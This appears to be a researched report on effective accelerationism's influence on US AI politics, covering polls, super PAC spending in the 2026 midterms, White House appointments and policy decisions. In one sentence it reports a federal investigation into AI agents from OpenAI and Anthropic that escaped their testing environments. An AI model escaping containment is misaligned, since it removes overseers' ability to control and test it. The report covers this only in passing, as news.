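None of these questions asked people to choose between AI's benefits, such as medical cures, and laws to regulate it. In AP-NORC's poll, about half of adults said that promoting technological innovation should be a very or extremely important aim of government AI policy, and 64 per cent said that AI was developing too fast. These figures add up to about 114 per cent, so at least about 14 per cent of adults must hold both opinions, and the true share is probably much higher. About eight in ten also wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as a high priority.

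People who use AI do not necessarily approve of how it is developing. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one American in four uses a chatbot every day, but that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to write assignments and is frustrated that the government will not regulate it. They also interviewed a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico who worries that AI will make people lazy but says that "the speed doesn't really bother me". People who say AI is moving "too fast" may also mean different things, such as chatbots in schools, layoffs, data centres or the training of frontier models, and a law about one of these might not help people worried about another.

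Concern about AI may not decide how people vote. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 per cent preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. But in the same month, according to Hashim and colleagues, the pollster David Shor found that AI ranked only 22nd among voters' most important issues. Neither party had a clear lead in trust on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the subject, while 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

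Gage reports that in an NBC exit poll in November, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is compatible with the previous finding, despite the apparent conflict, because people can easily call an issue important when a pollster asks about it alone, but find it harder to rank it above prices or health care. The exit poll also combined AI and data centres in one question. Many people oppose data centres because of electricity bills or the use of nearby land, and may not mind how fast AI develops as long as the data centres are built elsewhere.

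## How the public message differs from the founding texts

Few voters want AI to develop faster, so people who campaign for speed have to appeal to other things voters care about. Politicians and super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give to candidates) mostly appeal to American leadership, jobs and competition with China. The founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* uses "thermodynamic" or a variant of it five times but never mentions America, jobs or medicine. It mentions the Chinese Communist Party once, as an example of a surveillance state rather than as a rival.

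Investors' writings fall between the founding texts and the public message. The most important are Andreessen's two essays from 2023 and the "Little Tech Agenda", which he and Ben Horowitz published in July 2024 to explain their firm's political aims.

| | Founders' writings | Investors' essays and policy papers | Messages to voters and officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A larger, more intelligent civilisation that uses more energy | Abundance, longer lives and successful American start-ups | American leadership, growth and jobs |
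| Reason for speed | The universe favours growth, and free markets adapt best | Technology drives growth, and delay costs lives | China will win if America slows down |
| Place of human beings | One form of intelligence among many | Masters of technology and its beneficiaries | Workers, patients and citizens |
| Main danger | Stagnation under central control | Stagnation, regulatory capture and Chinese dominance | Losing to China, and conflicting state laws |
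| Named enemy | "Anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism | The precautionary principle and advocates of AI regulation | China, "doomers", effective altruists and some state legislators |
| Policy wanted | Let the market find the uses of AI | Few new rules, and none that only large companies can afford | One national law in place of many state laws |

### What drops out

The first thing missing from the public message is thermodynamics, though Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 keeps some of what the founders built on it. He borrows Land's idea of a "techno-capital machine". He also wants to raise everyone's energy use to the American level and then multiply it by a thousand. Americans use roughly 10 kilowatts each, so 8 billion people using a thousand times as much would need about 80,000 terawatts, or two-thirds of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. That is close to the scale of the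 founders' ambition, but Andreessen wants the energy for what people could do with it, while the founders treat the growth of energy use as progress in itself.

The Little Tech Agenda contains no physics. Andreessen and Horowitz call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, and they complain about hostile regulators and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. They argue that American supremacy in technology depends on start-ups, and promise to support or oppose politicians of any party on this issue alone. AI is only one of the industries they want to protect.

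Energy also appears in the public message, as something to build. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* describes a joint appearance by the governors of Oklahoma and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, who presented data centres and their power supply as a way to bring investment and jobs to their states.

The public message leaves out the founders' idea of machine successors. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that people will always be the masters of technology. President Trump goes further and promises that machines will never replace people. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, quotes him telling Jensen Huang, "The robots will not be taking over." Trump and the founders both dismiss the fear of AI, but for nearly opposite reasons, since some of the founders would welcome machine successors.

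### What comes in

Investors added competition with China to the public message. The founders' theory gives no reason to prefer one country over another, because a data centre in Shenzhen uses energy just as well as one in Texas. Andreessen warned about Chinese dominance in June 2023, and two years later this had become a standard argument in the industry's campaigns. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes a new super PAC with money to defend AI's growth "as critical to countering China". *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that only China was happy about it.

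Promises of jobs and cures also come from outside the *Notes*. When OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, it promised American leadership and hundreds of thousands of American jobs, and at the White House launch the executives talked about curing diseases. The promise of cures is a shorter version of Andreessen's argument about the harm of delay. The jobs have less to do with AI itself, since building a data centre would employ electricians and construction workers whatever its computers were used for.

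The most important addition is the demand for one national law. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the consistent aim of the industry's super PACs, which argue that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China. This demand is hard to reconcile with the founders' enthusiasm for competing forms of government. An accelerationist can reply that a permissive national law would leave companies freer than a mixture of permissive and strict state laws. That is true as long as the law stays permissive, but if a later Congress made it strict, companies could not escape it by moving to another state.

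The movement's founders suspected regulatory capture, and the White House has voiced the same suspicion. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He also said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Andreessen and Horowitz made the argument about regulatory capture on behalf of small companies, but they now fund a super PAC together with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies in the world.

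### Advertisements about other subjects

That super PAC, Leading the Future, began work in August 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety standards for AI. One of the group's affiliates ran an advertisement attacking him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration agents use. Bores says he left Palantir because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of the super PAC's donors, co-founded the company. In a Republican primary in Texas, another affiliate promoted the lawyer Chris Gober as a conservative who would support Trump.

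Neither advertisement argued for a position on AI policy. Two examples are too few to show what share of the year's advertisements mentioned AI, and there does not appear to be a published count. But both fit the group's model, which was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily to punish and reward candidates in 2024. The AI super PACs copied it, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Fairshake's advertisements against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, attacked her over campaign donations and did not mention cryptocurrency.

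A super PAC trying to defeat a candidate has good reason to use whatever subject moves voters most. The group publicly announced that it opposed Bores over AI, and he told Semafor that he appreciated its directness. Its television ads, however, were about immigration. Attacking him for regulating AI might even have helped him, since most Americans want more regulation.

Leading the Future also has an advocacy arm, Build American AI, which campaigns openly for a national AI law. The group therefore avoids mentioning AI only in its advertisements about candidates. This omission may be the best evidence of how the industry judges public opinion, because campaigns usually test their messages before paying to broadcast them.

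### How AI executives write

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) is the most systematic study of the language that technology leaders use about AI. Pérez-Urbina, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, uses the phrase "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" for an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. The study describes effective accelerationism as a form of this trust that makes speeding up technology a moral duty.

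Pérez-Urbina defined an "AI executive elite" of 19 people: the chief executives and technology chiefs of the leading AI companies and Nvidia, partners at four venture capital firms, and two prominent individuals, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. The analysis covers two texts each from only seven of them: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. These seven had published the most on the subject, in the most separate pieces, since 2017.

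The method was to label individual sentences. One label marks a claim that technology is the main driver of progress, for example, and another marks a dismissal of somebody's concern as ignorant. Pérez-Urbina counted the labels per 1,000 words, gave the stronger ones double weight, and added them into a "pro" score and an "anti" score. Two measures follow:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = smaller score / (pro + anti)

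Suppose a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that call technology the driver of progress, which count double, and four that overvalue efficiency, which count once. Their score per 1,000 words is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. If the essay's answers to critics add 2, the pro score is 10. With an anti score of 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 5/15, or 0.33. A completely one-sided text has a balance of 0, and an evenly divided one has a balance of 0.5.

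The executives differed widely. Both of Andreessen's essays were extremely one-sided in their enthusiasm, while Amodei's 2023 speech on his company's safety policy was almost as one-sided in the opposite direction. Ten of the 14 texts promised near-utopia and claimed that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Every text except Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged risks, then justified them or offered something like a technical fix.

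Five of the seven authors also scored higher for enthusiasm in their later text, and the most extreme scores in both directions came after the release of ChatGPT. Pichai, for example, wrote in 2020 that AI needed regulation, and by 2025 he was warning against policy that would hold back innovation. Pérez-Urbina attributes the shift to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition, rivalry with China and a reaction against the earlier emphasis on safety.

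Two texts per author are not enough to establish a trend, as the study partly acknowledges. Amodei's speech was for a government summit on AI safety and his later essay was about the benefits of AI, so the difference between them may reflect the occasion more than a change of mind. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and an author who answers a criticism with a good counter-argument is scored as more devoted to technology. The study leaves out podcasts and social media posts, which excludes Musk and much of what voters hear. It does not measure whether the texts changed opinion or policy.

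The study's main limitation for this comparison is that its corpus contains nothing by Verdon or his co-founders, and none of its labels covers thermodynamics or machine successors. It does show that AI executives do not share a single doctrine, and that people who write about AI for the public change what they emphasise.

### Effective altruism as an official enemy

"Effective altruism", the name of the movement the founders opposed, is the only part of their vocabulary that has clearly reached the government. In mid-September 2026, after Amodei's call for slower AI development had sent chip stocks down, the X account @DoWCTO posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, adds that the post promised the United States would "continue to be AI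 DOMINANT!"

The account's name stands for the chief technology officer of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Emil Michael, an under secretary, holds that position. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, credits a screenshot of the post to the same account and treats the post as part of a wider campaign by the administration. The post was published at about 12.30 p.m. in Washington on 14 September, according to the time encoded in its X identification number. About five hours later the account shared a clip of Michael on Fox News, where he called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian".

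Only the "Americanism" wording of the slogan can safely be attributed to the department. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, an opinion article in a London student newspaper, describes a similar picture with a more dramatic caption, "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country", and dates it to 16 September. Scribner, Forlini and Futrelle all quote the "Americanism" wording, and Scribner's article appeared on 15 September. The "NEVER" sentence could come from a second post, a part of the first that the others left out, or a mistake. Mathur also wrongly credits Andreessen with helping to launch e/acc.

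Officials had attacked effective altruism before. Earlier in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and the company refused. *Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces his statement, in which he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its "defective altruism". Anthropic's early staff and funders had many ties to the movement, but Scribner notes that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

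The evidence linking the post to effective accelerationism is weak, although the movement had named the same enemy four years earlier. David Sacks, an ally, is a more likely source. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) summarised as an alleged $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. Futrelle writes that Sacks had been attacking effective altruism for several years and that Breitbart and the New York Post had taken up the theme.

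The officials' complaints also differ from the founders'. Verdon objects that effective altruists maximise pleasure instead of the growth of civilisation. Hegseth objected to a supplier's conditions, and the administration generally argues that caution would help China. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Peter Singer (2026), the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, mentions an internal White House memo that accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families", a reference to its work on animal welfare. Singer is defending his own movement and gives only that phrase, so the memo is weak evidence. If he quotes the memo correctly, the White House was appealing to people who dislike animal activists, most of whom will have no view on AGI.

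### Concealment, translation or different beliefs

Accelerationists might be hiding their beliefs, or stating them in words that more people will accept. Or the people who address the public may never have held the founders' beliefs.

Concealment of the doctrine is the least likely explanation for the difference. The founders published the *Notes* openly, and Verdon defended his views in 2026 on several podcasts, including one from Andreessen's firm. The candidate advertisements do conceal the donors' interest in AI law, but donors who had never heard of dissipative adaptation would have the same reason to conceal it.

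The public message is more plausibly a simplified version of the founding texts, because every political movement simplifies its case. An economist who supports free trade will talk to voters about cheaper shoes before mentioning comparative advantage. But a simplified case should keep the same conclusions, and some of the founders' conclusions have changed or disappeared. The right to own computing power, which Verdon advocates, is not among the super PACs' main demands, and Trump's promise that machines will not take over contradicts the founders' hope for successors to humanity.

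The third explanation accounts for most of the difference. Trump, Vance and Sacks do not publicly identify with effective accelerationism, and they have their own reasons to want fast AI development, including the stock market and military power. The movement's founders did not write their speeches, so there is no reason to expect the speeches to discuss thermodynamics.

A difference between people cannot explain the change in Andreessen's message, because he used the label and had a part in both the investors' texts and the campaigns. In 2023 he wrote about Land's machine and a thousandfold increase in energy. In 2024 he co-wrote an agenda that mentions neither, and by 2026 he was funding a group that attacked a candidate over immigration software. He has argued from human benefit throughout, so he probably chose the parts of his case that suited each audience, though he may also have lost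 interest in the rest.

Private records would be the best way to tell the explanations apart. If donors discussed machine successors among themselves but told their staff to avoid the subject, they were concealing their views. If their private messages made the same case about China and profits as their public ones, they probably believe it. A speaker who openly gives engineers the argument from physics and senators the argument about China, in support of the same bill, is translating the case for each audience. The timing of changes would also help, since a phrase that a campaign drops just after a bad poll was probably tactical.

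## Money, appointments and access

Accelerationists and their allies got a hearing in Washington without needing the support of most voters. They backed Donald Trump in 2024, and several then joined his administration or its advisory bodies. In 2026 they also spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. They still have access to the president, but their most expensive efforts in the 2026 general election failed.

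### The endorsement of July 2024

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz came to election politics late. Near the end of 2023 their firm, often called a16z, announced that its partners would start donating to candidates they saw as "advancing technology", according to Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024). On 16 July 2024, eleven days after they published *The Little Tech Agenda*, the two men endorsed Trump in a 90-minute podcast, in which Horowitz apologised to his mother. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reports three main reasons:

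- Tax: The Biden administration had proposed a 25 per cent tax that would reach unrealised gains, meaning increases in the value of things the owner has not sold. It would apply to people worth more than $100 million. A founder whose shares rose by $200 million on paper might owe up to $50 million in cash. Andreessen called this "the final straw".
- AI: Andreessen said that Biden's executive order would create an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of large companies protected by the government. He also said that officials had told the two men they could classify whole areas of mathematics, as an earlier government had classified nuclear physics.
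- Cryptocurrency: They accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of trying to crush the industry by suing companies one at a time.

The tax was milder than they described. The Treasury's published plan let people whose wealth was mostly in hard-to-sell assets, as a founder's usually is, put off the tax on those assets until they sold them, in return for an extra charge. Congress never passed the tax. The AI order did not restrict mathematics, so that fear is based on Andreessen's account of a private conversation.

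Verdon also fears a government-protected cartel, so this part of the endorsement overlaps with effective accelerationism. But an investor who had never heard of the movement could have given all three reasons, and AI does not seem to have been the most important. Andreessen said the tax had finally persuaded him, while according to Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024), the two men took cryptocurrency policy most personally. Horowitz told listeners that "the future of our business" was at stake.

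Andreessen and Horowitz joined a group of technology investors who had already chosen Trump. David Sacks had hosted a San Francisco fundraiser that brought in $12 million for him, Fortune (2024) reported, and Elon Musk had just endorsed him. By then, Andreessen and Horowitz were among the ten biggest donors of the election cycle.

Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, as the firm wanted. But despite the endorsement, he later went against another of the agenda's requests, more high-skilled immigration. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers.

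### Posts in the administration

Trump chose Sacks as his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. Sacks worked as a special government employee, a temporary status. The law forbids such employees to work on matters in which they have a financial interest, so he took steps to sell his holdings in some companies. He left the post in March 2026 but still talks to Trump and argues for light regulation, according to Curi (2026), in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*.

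The same month, Trump made Sacks co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts who advise without pay. The other co-chair is Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) names 13 other members, including Andreessen, the investor David Friedberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) notes that almost all of the 13 are current or former chief executives and that university scientists are nearly absent. The list also leaves out Musk and Sam Altman, who both lead AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

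Andreessen appears to be the only person on the council who has used the e/acc label. Two members, Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, run a nuclear fission company and a fusion company respectively. Data centres' need for electricity is enough to explain their appointments, though the founders of effective accelerationism would welcome them.

| Person | Role | Relation to effective accelerationism |
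|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Member of the science council | Used the label in 2023 |
| David Sacks | White House AI adviser, then co-chair of the science council | Ally who does not avow the doctrine |
| Michael Kratsios | Science adviser and co-chair of the council | No known avowal |
| David Friedberg | Member of the science council | No known avowal |
| Sriram Krishnan | Former senior White House adviser on AI, previously at a16z | No known avowal |
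| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office, and a16z's first employee | No known avowal |
| Jim O'Neill | Former deputy health secretary | Interested in the movement, but it is unclear whether he used the label |

O'Neill is the closest thing to a second effective accelerationist in high office, but the evidence is thin, because The New Atlantis did not specify whether he was among those who had used the label. He became deputy secretary of Health and Human Services in June 2025 and also became acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that August, according to the Foresight Institute's *Jim O'Neill*. He had earlier led a foundation for rejuvenation research and often criticised the Food and Drug Administration, so he may well have wanted faster medical progress independently of effective accelerationism.

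O'Neill lost both posts in a reorganisation in February 2026. Trump then nominated him to direct the National Science Foundation, which had lacked a permanent leader for almost a year, as the University of Washington's *Jim O'Neill nominated as NSF director* (2026) reports. The foundation funds a good deal of academic AI research, so the post would bring him much closer to the movement's main concern.

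Personal connections explain these appointments at least as well as doctrine does. Sacks worked with Peter Thiel at PayPal and wrote for a student newspaper that Thiel founded. O'Neill ran Thiel's foundation, and Thiel introduced JD Vance to Trump in 2021, Fortune (2024) reported. Fortune's *Peter Thiel's deep state* (2025) concluded that the network Thiel had built over his career was staffing the administration. Andreessen's firm is a second such network, since Kupor and Krishnan both worked there. If Trump had been choosing people for their belief in effective accelerationism, Verdon would have been an obvious candidate, but he does not appear to hold any government post.

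In September 2026 Trump announced that he would create an "AI Force" and appoint a new AI czar. According to Curi, the announcement surprised his advisers. Kupor, Krishnan and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya were among the possible candidates, but Trump gave the main job to his intelligence director, Jay Clayton (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*). Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term.

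Kupor did become one of the three other leaders of what Trump now calls the Super Intelligence Force. The remaining two are Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The force has no budget or legal powers of its own. Ferguson is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments, which suggests he does not want to leave AI companies alone.

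### The "All-In" podcast

Two of the four regular hosts of "All-In", Sacks and Friedberg, sit on the science council. The other two are Palihapitiya and Jason Calacanis, who often criticises Trump over Iran and inflation. The group's access extends beyond AI. Brad Gerstner, who frequently fills in for an absent host, helped to devise Trump Accounts, a federal scheme of investment accounts for children.

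Basu argues that the show's network now supplies the White House with ideas and staff. In September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher's warnings about AI caused alarm in Washington, the hosts spent much of their next episode describing the reaction as an organised "doomer" campaign. Trump made his "hoax" call to the show's conference three days later.

The sequence suggests influence but does not prove it. Trump could have taken the idea from the podcast, from Sacks in private, or reached it on his own, since he had staked much of his presidency on AI and did not welcome fears about it. The hosts may also have been following Trump, because investors have good reason to say what a friendly president likes to hear. Basu treats the podcast as a centre of AI accelerationism, but none of the hosts is known to openly embrace the founders' doctrine.

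White House spokesman Kush Desai told Axios that Trump has always listened to "a variety of opinions" from experts, and that his open line to technology leaders had widened America's lead. Trump does hear from people who disagree with Sacks. He met the heads of the largest AI companies shortly before he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for slower progress, signed a short safety accord with him.

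But a president can meet many people and still rely on a few. Someone who attends one meeting has much less influence than someone who can call the president whenever a decision is near. None of the 13 people on the science council's first list is known for wanting stricter AI laws, and nearly all of them have a financial interest in technology. A list of who spoke to Trump before particular decisions would test Desai's claim better than the number of opinions Trump has heard.

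### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Congress would have to pass the single national AI law that the industry wants, so access to Trump is not enough. The super PAC network Leading the Future was meant to help get it passed. The network supports Democratic candidates through one arm, Think Big, and Republican candidates through another, American Mission.

The network started with about $100 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Gage lists another $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman. Of these four donors, only Andreessen, who gave a third of the $75 million, has used the e/acc label. The other three have similar aims and a large financial interest in AI.

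Leading the Future's most expensive campaign was against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. It spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, which is so Democratic that the primary in effect chooses its member of Congress. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

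Leading the Future achieved its immediate aim of keeping Bores out of Congress. But Bores's side had nearly twice as much money, so his defeat is weak evidence that money decided the race. Lasher, who beat him, also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores did not lose to an opponent of regulation.

The network may have cared more about deterring other politicians than about defeating Bores. If legislators expect a multimillion-dollar campaign against anyone who writes an AI law, some will avoid the subject. This works only if the threat is one-sided, and a legislator who watched the New York race could equally conclude that sponsoring an AI safety law attracts $15 million in support. Bores himself said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept.

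The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, because paying such companies can hide who ultimately receives the money. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### What the totals count

Reported figures for the 2026 spending range from a few million dollars to $250 million, and most of them are compatible. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political money, gives the largest figure in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), which adds cryptocurrency and AI groups together.

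| Amount | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | All crypto and AI super PACs, in primaries and the general election | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs only, across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan, from White's tracker |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs only, up to 6 November | Gage |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, in primaries only | Sledge |
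| $27.9 million | AI super PACs that favour light regulation | Gage |
| $21.3 million | Money for and against Bores, added together | Sledge |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future, in the general election | Stan |

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of its total to crypto. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which agrees with Stan's figure. Gage's total is about $7 million lower, probably because it comes from a different tracker with its own date and list of groups.

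Groups on the accelerationists' side, which campaign for lightly regulated AI, accounted for only about one dollar in nine of the $250 million. Gage attributes $27.9 million to them and $44.4 million, about 60 per cent more, to groups that want more safety rules or more control over the industry.

Sledge's figure of $21.3 million for Bores is also easy to misread, because it covers everything the two networks spent "supporting or opposing" him, and most of that was support. Stan's separate figures add up to about $23 million, and rounding and later filings could explain the small difference.

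AI groups mostly stayed out of close races in the autumn. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White's *Election results* shows $92.4 million of the $112 million in general-election money going to competitive races, but that figure includes spending by crypto groups, which put $64 million into the Ohio Senate race alone.

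Some of Leading the Future's money is harder to trace. The network began with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, so it seems to have used about $80 million, but recorded campaign spending by its whole side was only $27.9 million. Some of the opening sum may have been pledges. Its advocacy arm has also been running a separate campaign for a national law, and totals that count only spending for or against candidates exclude those costs.

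### The results in November

Leading the Future chose three competitive races in the general election and lost all of them. Its candidates were all Republicans.

In South Carolina, the network backed Darline Graham for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Estimates of the network's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million in the federal records that Gage cites to $4.8 million in Stan's report. White's figure of nearly $4.1 million includes the primary runoff. By any of these estimates, this was the most the AI industry spent on a close race that autumn.

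The network also spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st district. The third losing candidate it backed was Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st. White records $509,000 from the network for Buckhout in her primary, which she won, but mentions none in the general election. If that is right, the network lost two competitive general-election races and had helped to choose the losing candidate in another.

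Most of the network's successes came in safe seats. The exception was Florida's 25th district, where Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by the accelerationists' side, beat Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First, which wanted more regulation.

A smaller group, Alliance for a Better Future, promoted AI from the conservative side and did no better. It spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine, $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa and up to $81,000 on Roger Marshall in Kansas. All four Republican Senate candidates lost. The Kansas advertisement openly praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

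Public First is only partly Anthropic's network, although people often describe it that way. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, but Sledge reports that the company barred the use of its gifts on elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money, and Anthropic researchers also donated to the super PACs. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because gifts that fund the non-profit's other work free up more of the remaining donations for campaigns.

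The Democrats backed by Public First won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California won House seats. Of the five Republicans Gage names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. The network had hoped to show that both parties could support AI safety, and these results will make it harder to recruit Republican candidates.

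Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which Gage calls AI Populists, had the best record. They attacked candidates friendly to the AI industry, and Gage scores them 11 for 11. Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so they defeated ten people, nine Republicans and Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles.

### Money or a Democratic wave

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November, and many of these candidates would have won or lost whatever the AI groups did. Sorting the candidates that Gage and White name by party, and leaving out the safe seats that Leading the Future won, makes this clear:

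| Group | Democrats backed | Republicans backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Alliance for a Better Future | None | 0 of 4 won |
| Total | 5 of 5 won | 1 of 12 won |

A candidate's party predicts the result far better than the donors' position on AI. Public First is the most useful comparison because it promoted the same cause in both parties, with opposite results. Some of its money went to primaries, which its candidates won, so the November result is an unfair test of that spending.

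Leading the Future's three losses are weak evidence that its support did any harm. If each of the three Republicans it backed had a 30 per cent chance of winning in such a bad year for the party, all three would lose about a third of the time. The losses also don't prove that the money was useless, since the candidates might have lost by more without it. Comparing them with similar Republicans who received nothing would help, but three candidates are too few for a reliable answer.

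The network says it is committed to several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It can point to the defeat of Bores. Its spending in safe seats may earn goodwill from members of Congress who were certain to win, but victories in those seats provide very little evidence of its power over voters.

White uses Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, to show how misleading a win rate can be. Fairshake advertised victories in 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to losing candidates.

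Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His colleague Brockman is one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

The votes on data centres are harder to attribute to the Democratic wave, because ballot measures carry no party label. The industry lost 40 of 41 local votes across ten states, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost half of the losses were in Ohio. These places are not typical of the country, since a town usually votes on a data centre only after opponents have organised against one. Still, the losses are a serious problem for anyone who wants AI to grow as fast as possible, because companies need data centres to train larger models.

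## Which government decisions show accelerationist influence

The accelerationists' poor election results in November are a weak guide to their influence on government, because a group can lose elections and still get what it wants by appealing directly to the president. Examining individual decisions is a better way to judge that influence.

Influence here means that a decision would have gone otherwise without the movement or its allies. Nobody can rerun history to check, so the evidence is always indirect. Four kinds matter:

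- Access: whether accelerationists or their allies talked to the person deciding, and when.
- Wording: whether the official text repeats phrases or ideas that came from them.
- Changes: whether officials altered a draft after they objected, and in the direction they wanted.
- Rival causes: whether competition with China, companies protecting their own products, or party politics would have led to the same decision anyway.

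Access to officials is weaker evidence of influence than a changed draft, because lobbyists who fail often have access too. Some invented percentages illustrate the difference. Suppose there is initially a 50 per cent chance that a lobbyist changed an order. If 90 per cent of successful lobbyists have access, but so do 75 per cent of unsuccessful ones, learning that he had access raises the chance only to about 55 per cent. Suppose instead that officials removed a clause within days of his complaining about it. If that happens in 60 per cent of cases with influence and 15 per cent of cases without, the chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

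Showing that the doctrine itself influenced a decision is harder than showing that its allies did. The evidence would have to be a decision based on ideas particular to effective accelerationism, such as a right to own computing power, or one that an avowed effective accelerationist changed because of the doctrine. Andreessen has used the label, but when he opposes a law that could cost his firm money, his financial interest explains his opposition equally well.

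None of the decisions below shows clear influence by the doctrine. The allies' record is mixed:

| Decision | Influence by allies | Main other cause |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Probable, as part of a larger coalition | Opposition from big AI companies and senior Democrats |
| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Little | Party politics |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes, on the details | Competition with China |
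| Senate vote on state AI laws, July 2025 | They lost | Republican governors and child safety |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Strong | Lobbying by big AI companies |
| Weaker review of new models, June 2026 | The clearest case | Trump's own dislike of regulation |
| Export controls and a managed launch, June 2026 | They lost | National security |
| Trump's "hoax" statements, September 2026 | Plausible but unproven | Trump's political habits |
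| Choice of Jay Clayton to lead on AI, October 2026 | Little | Trump's own preference |

### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

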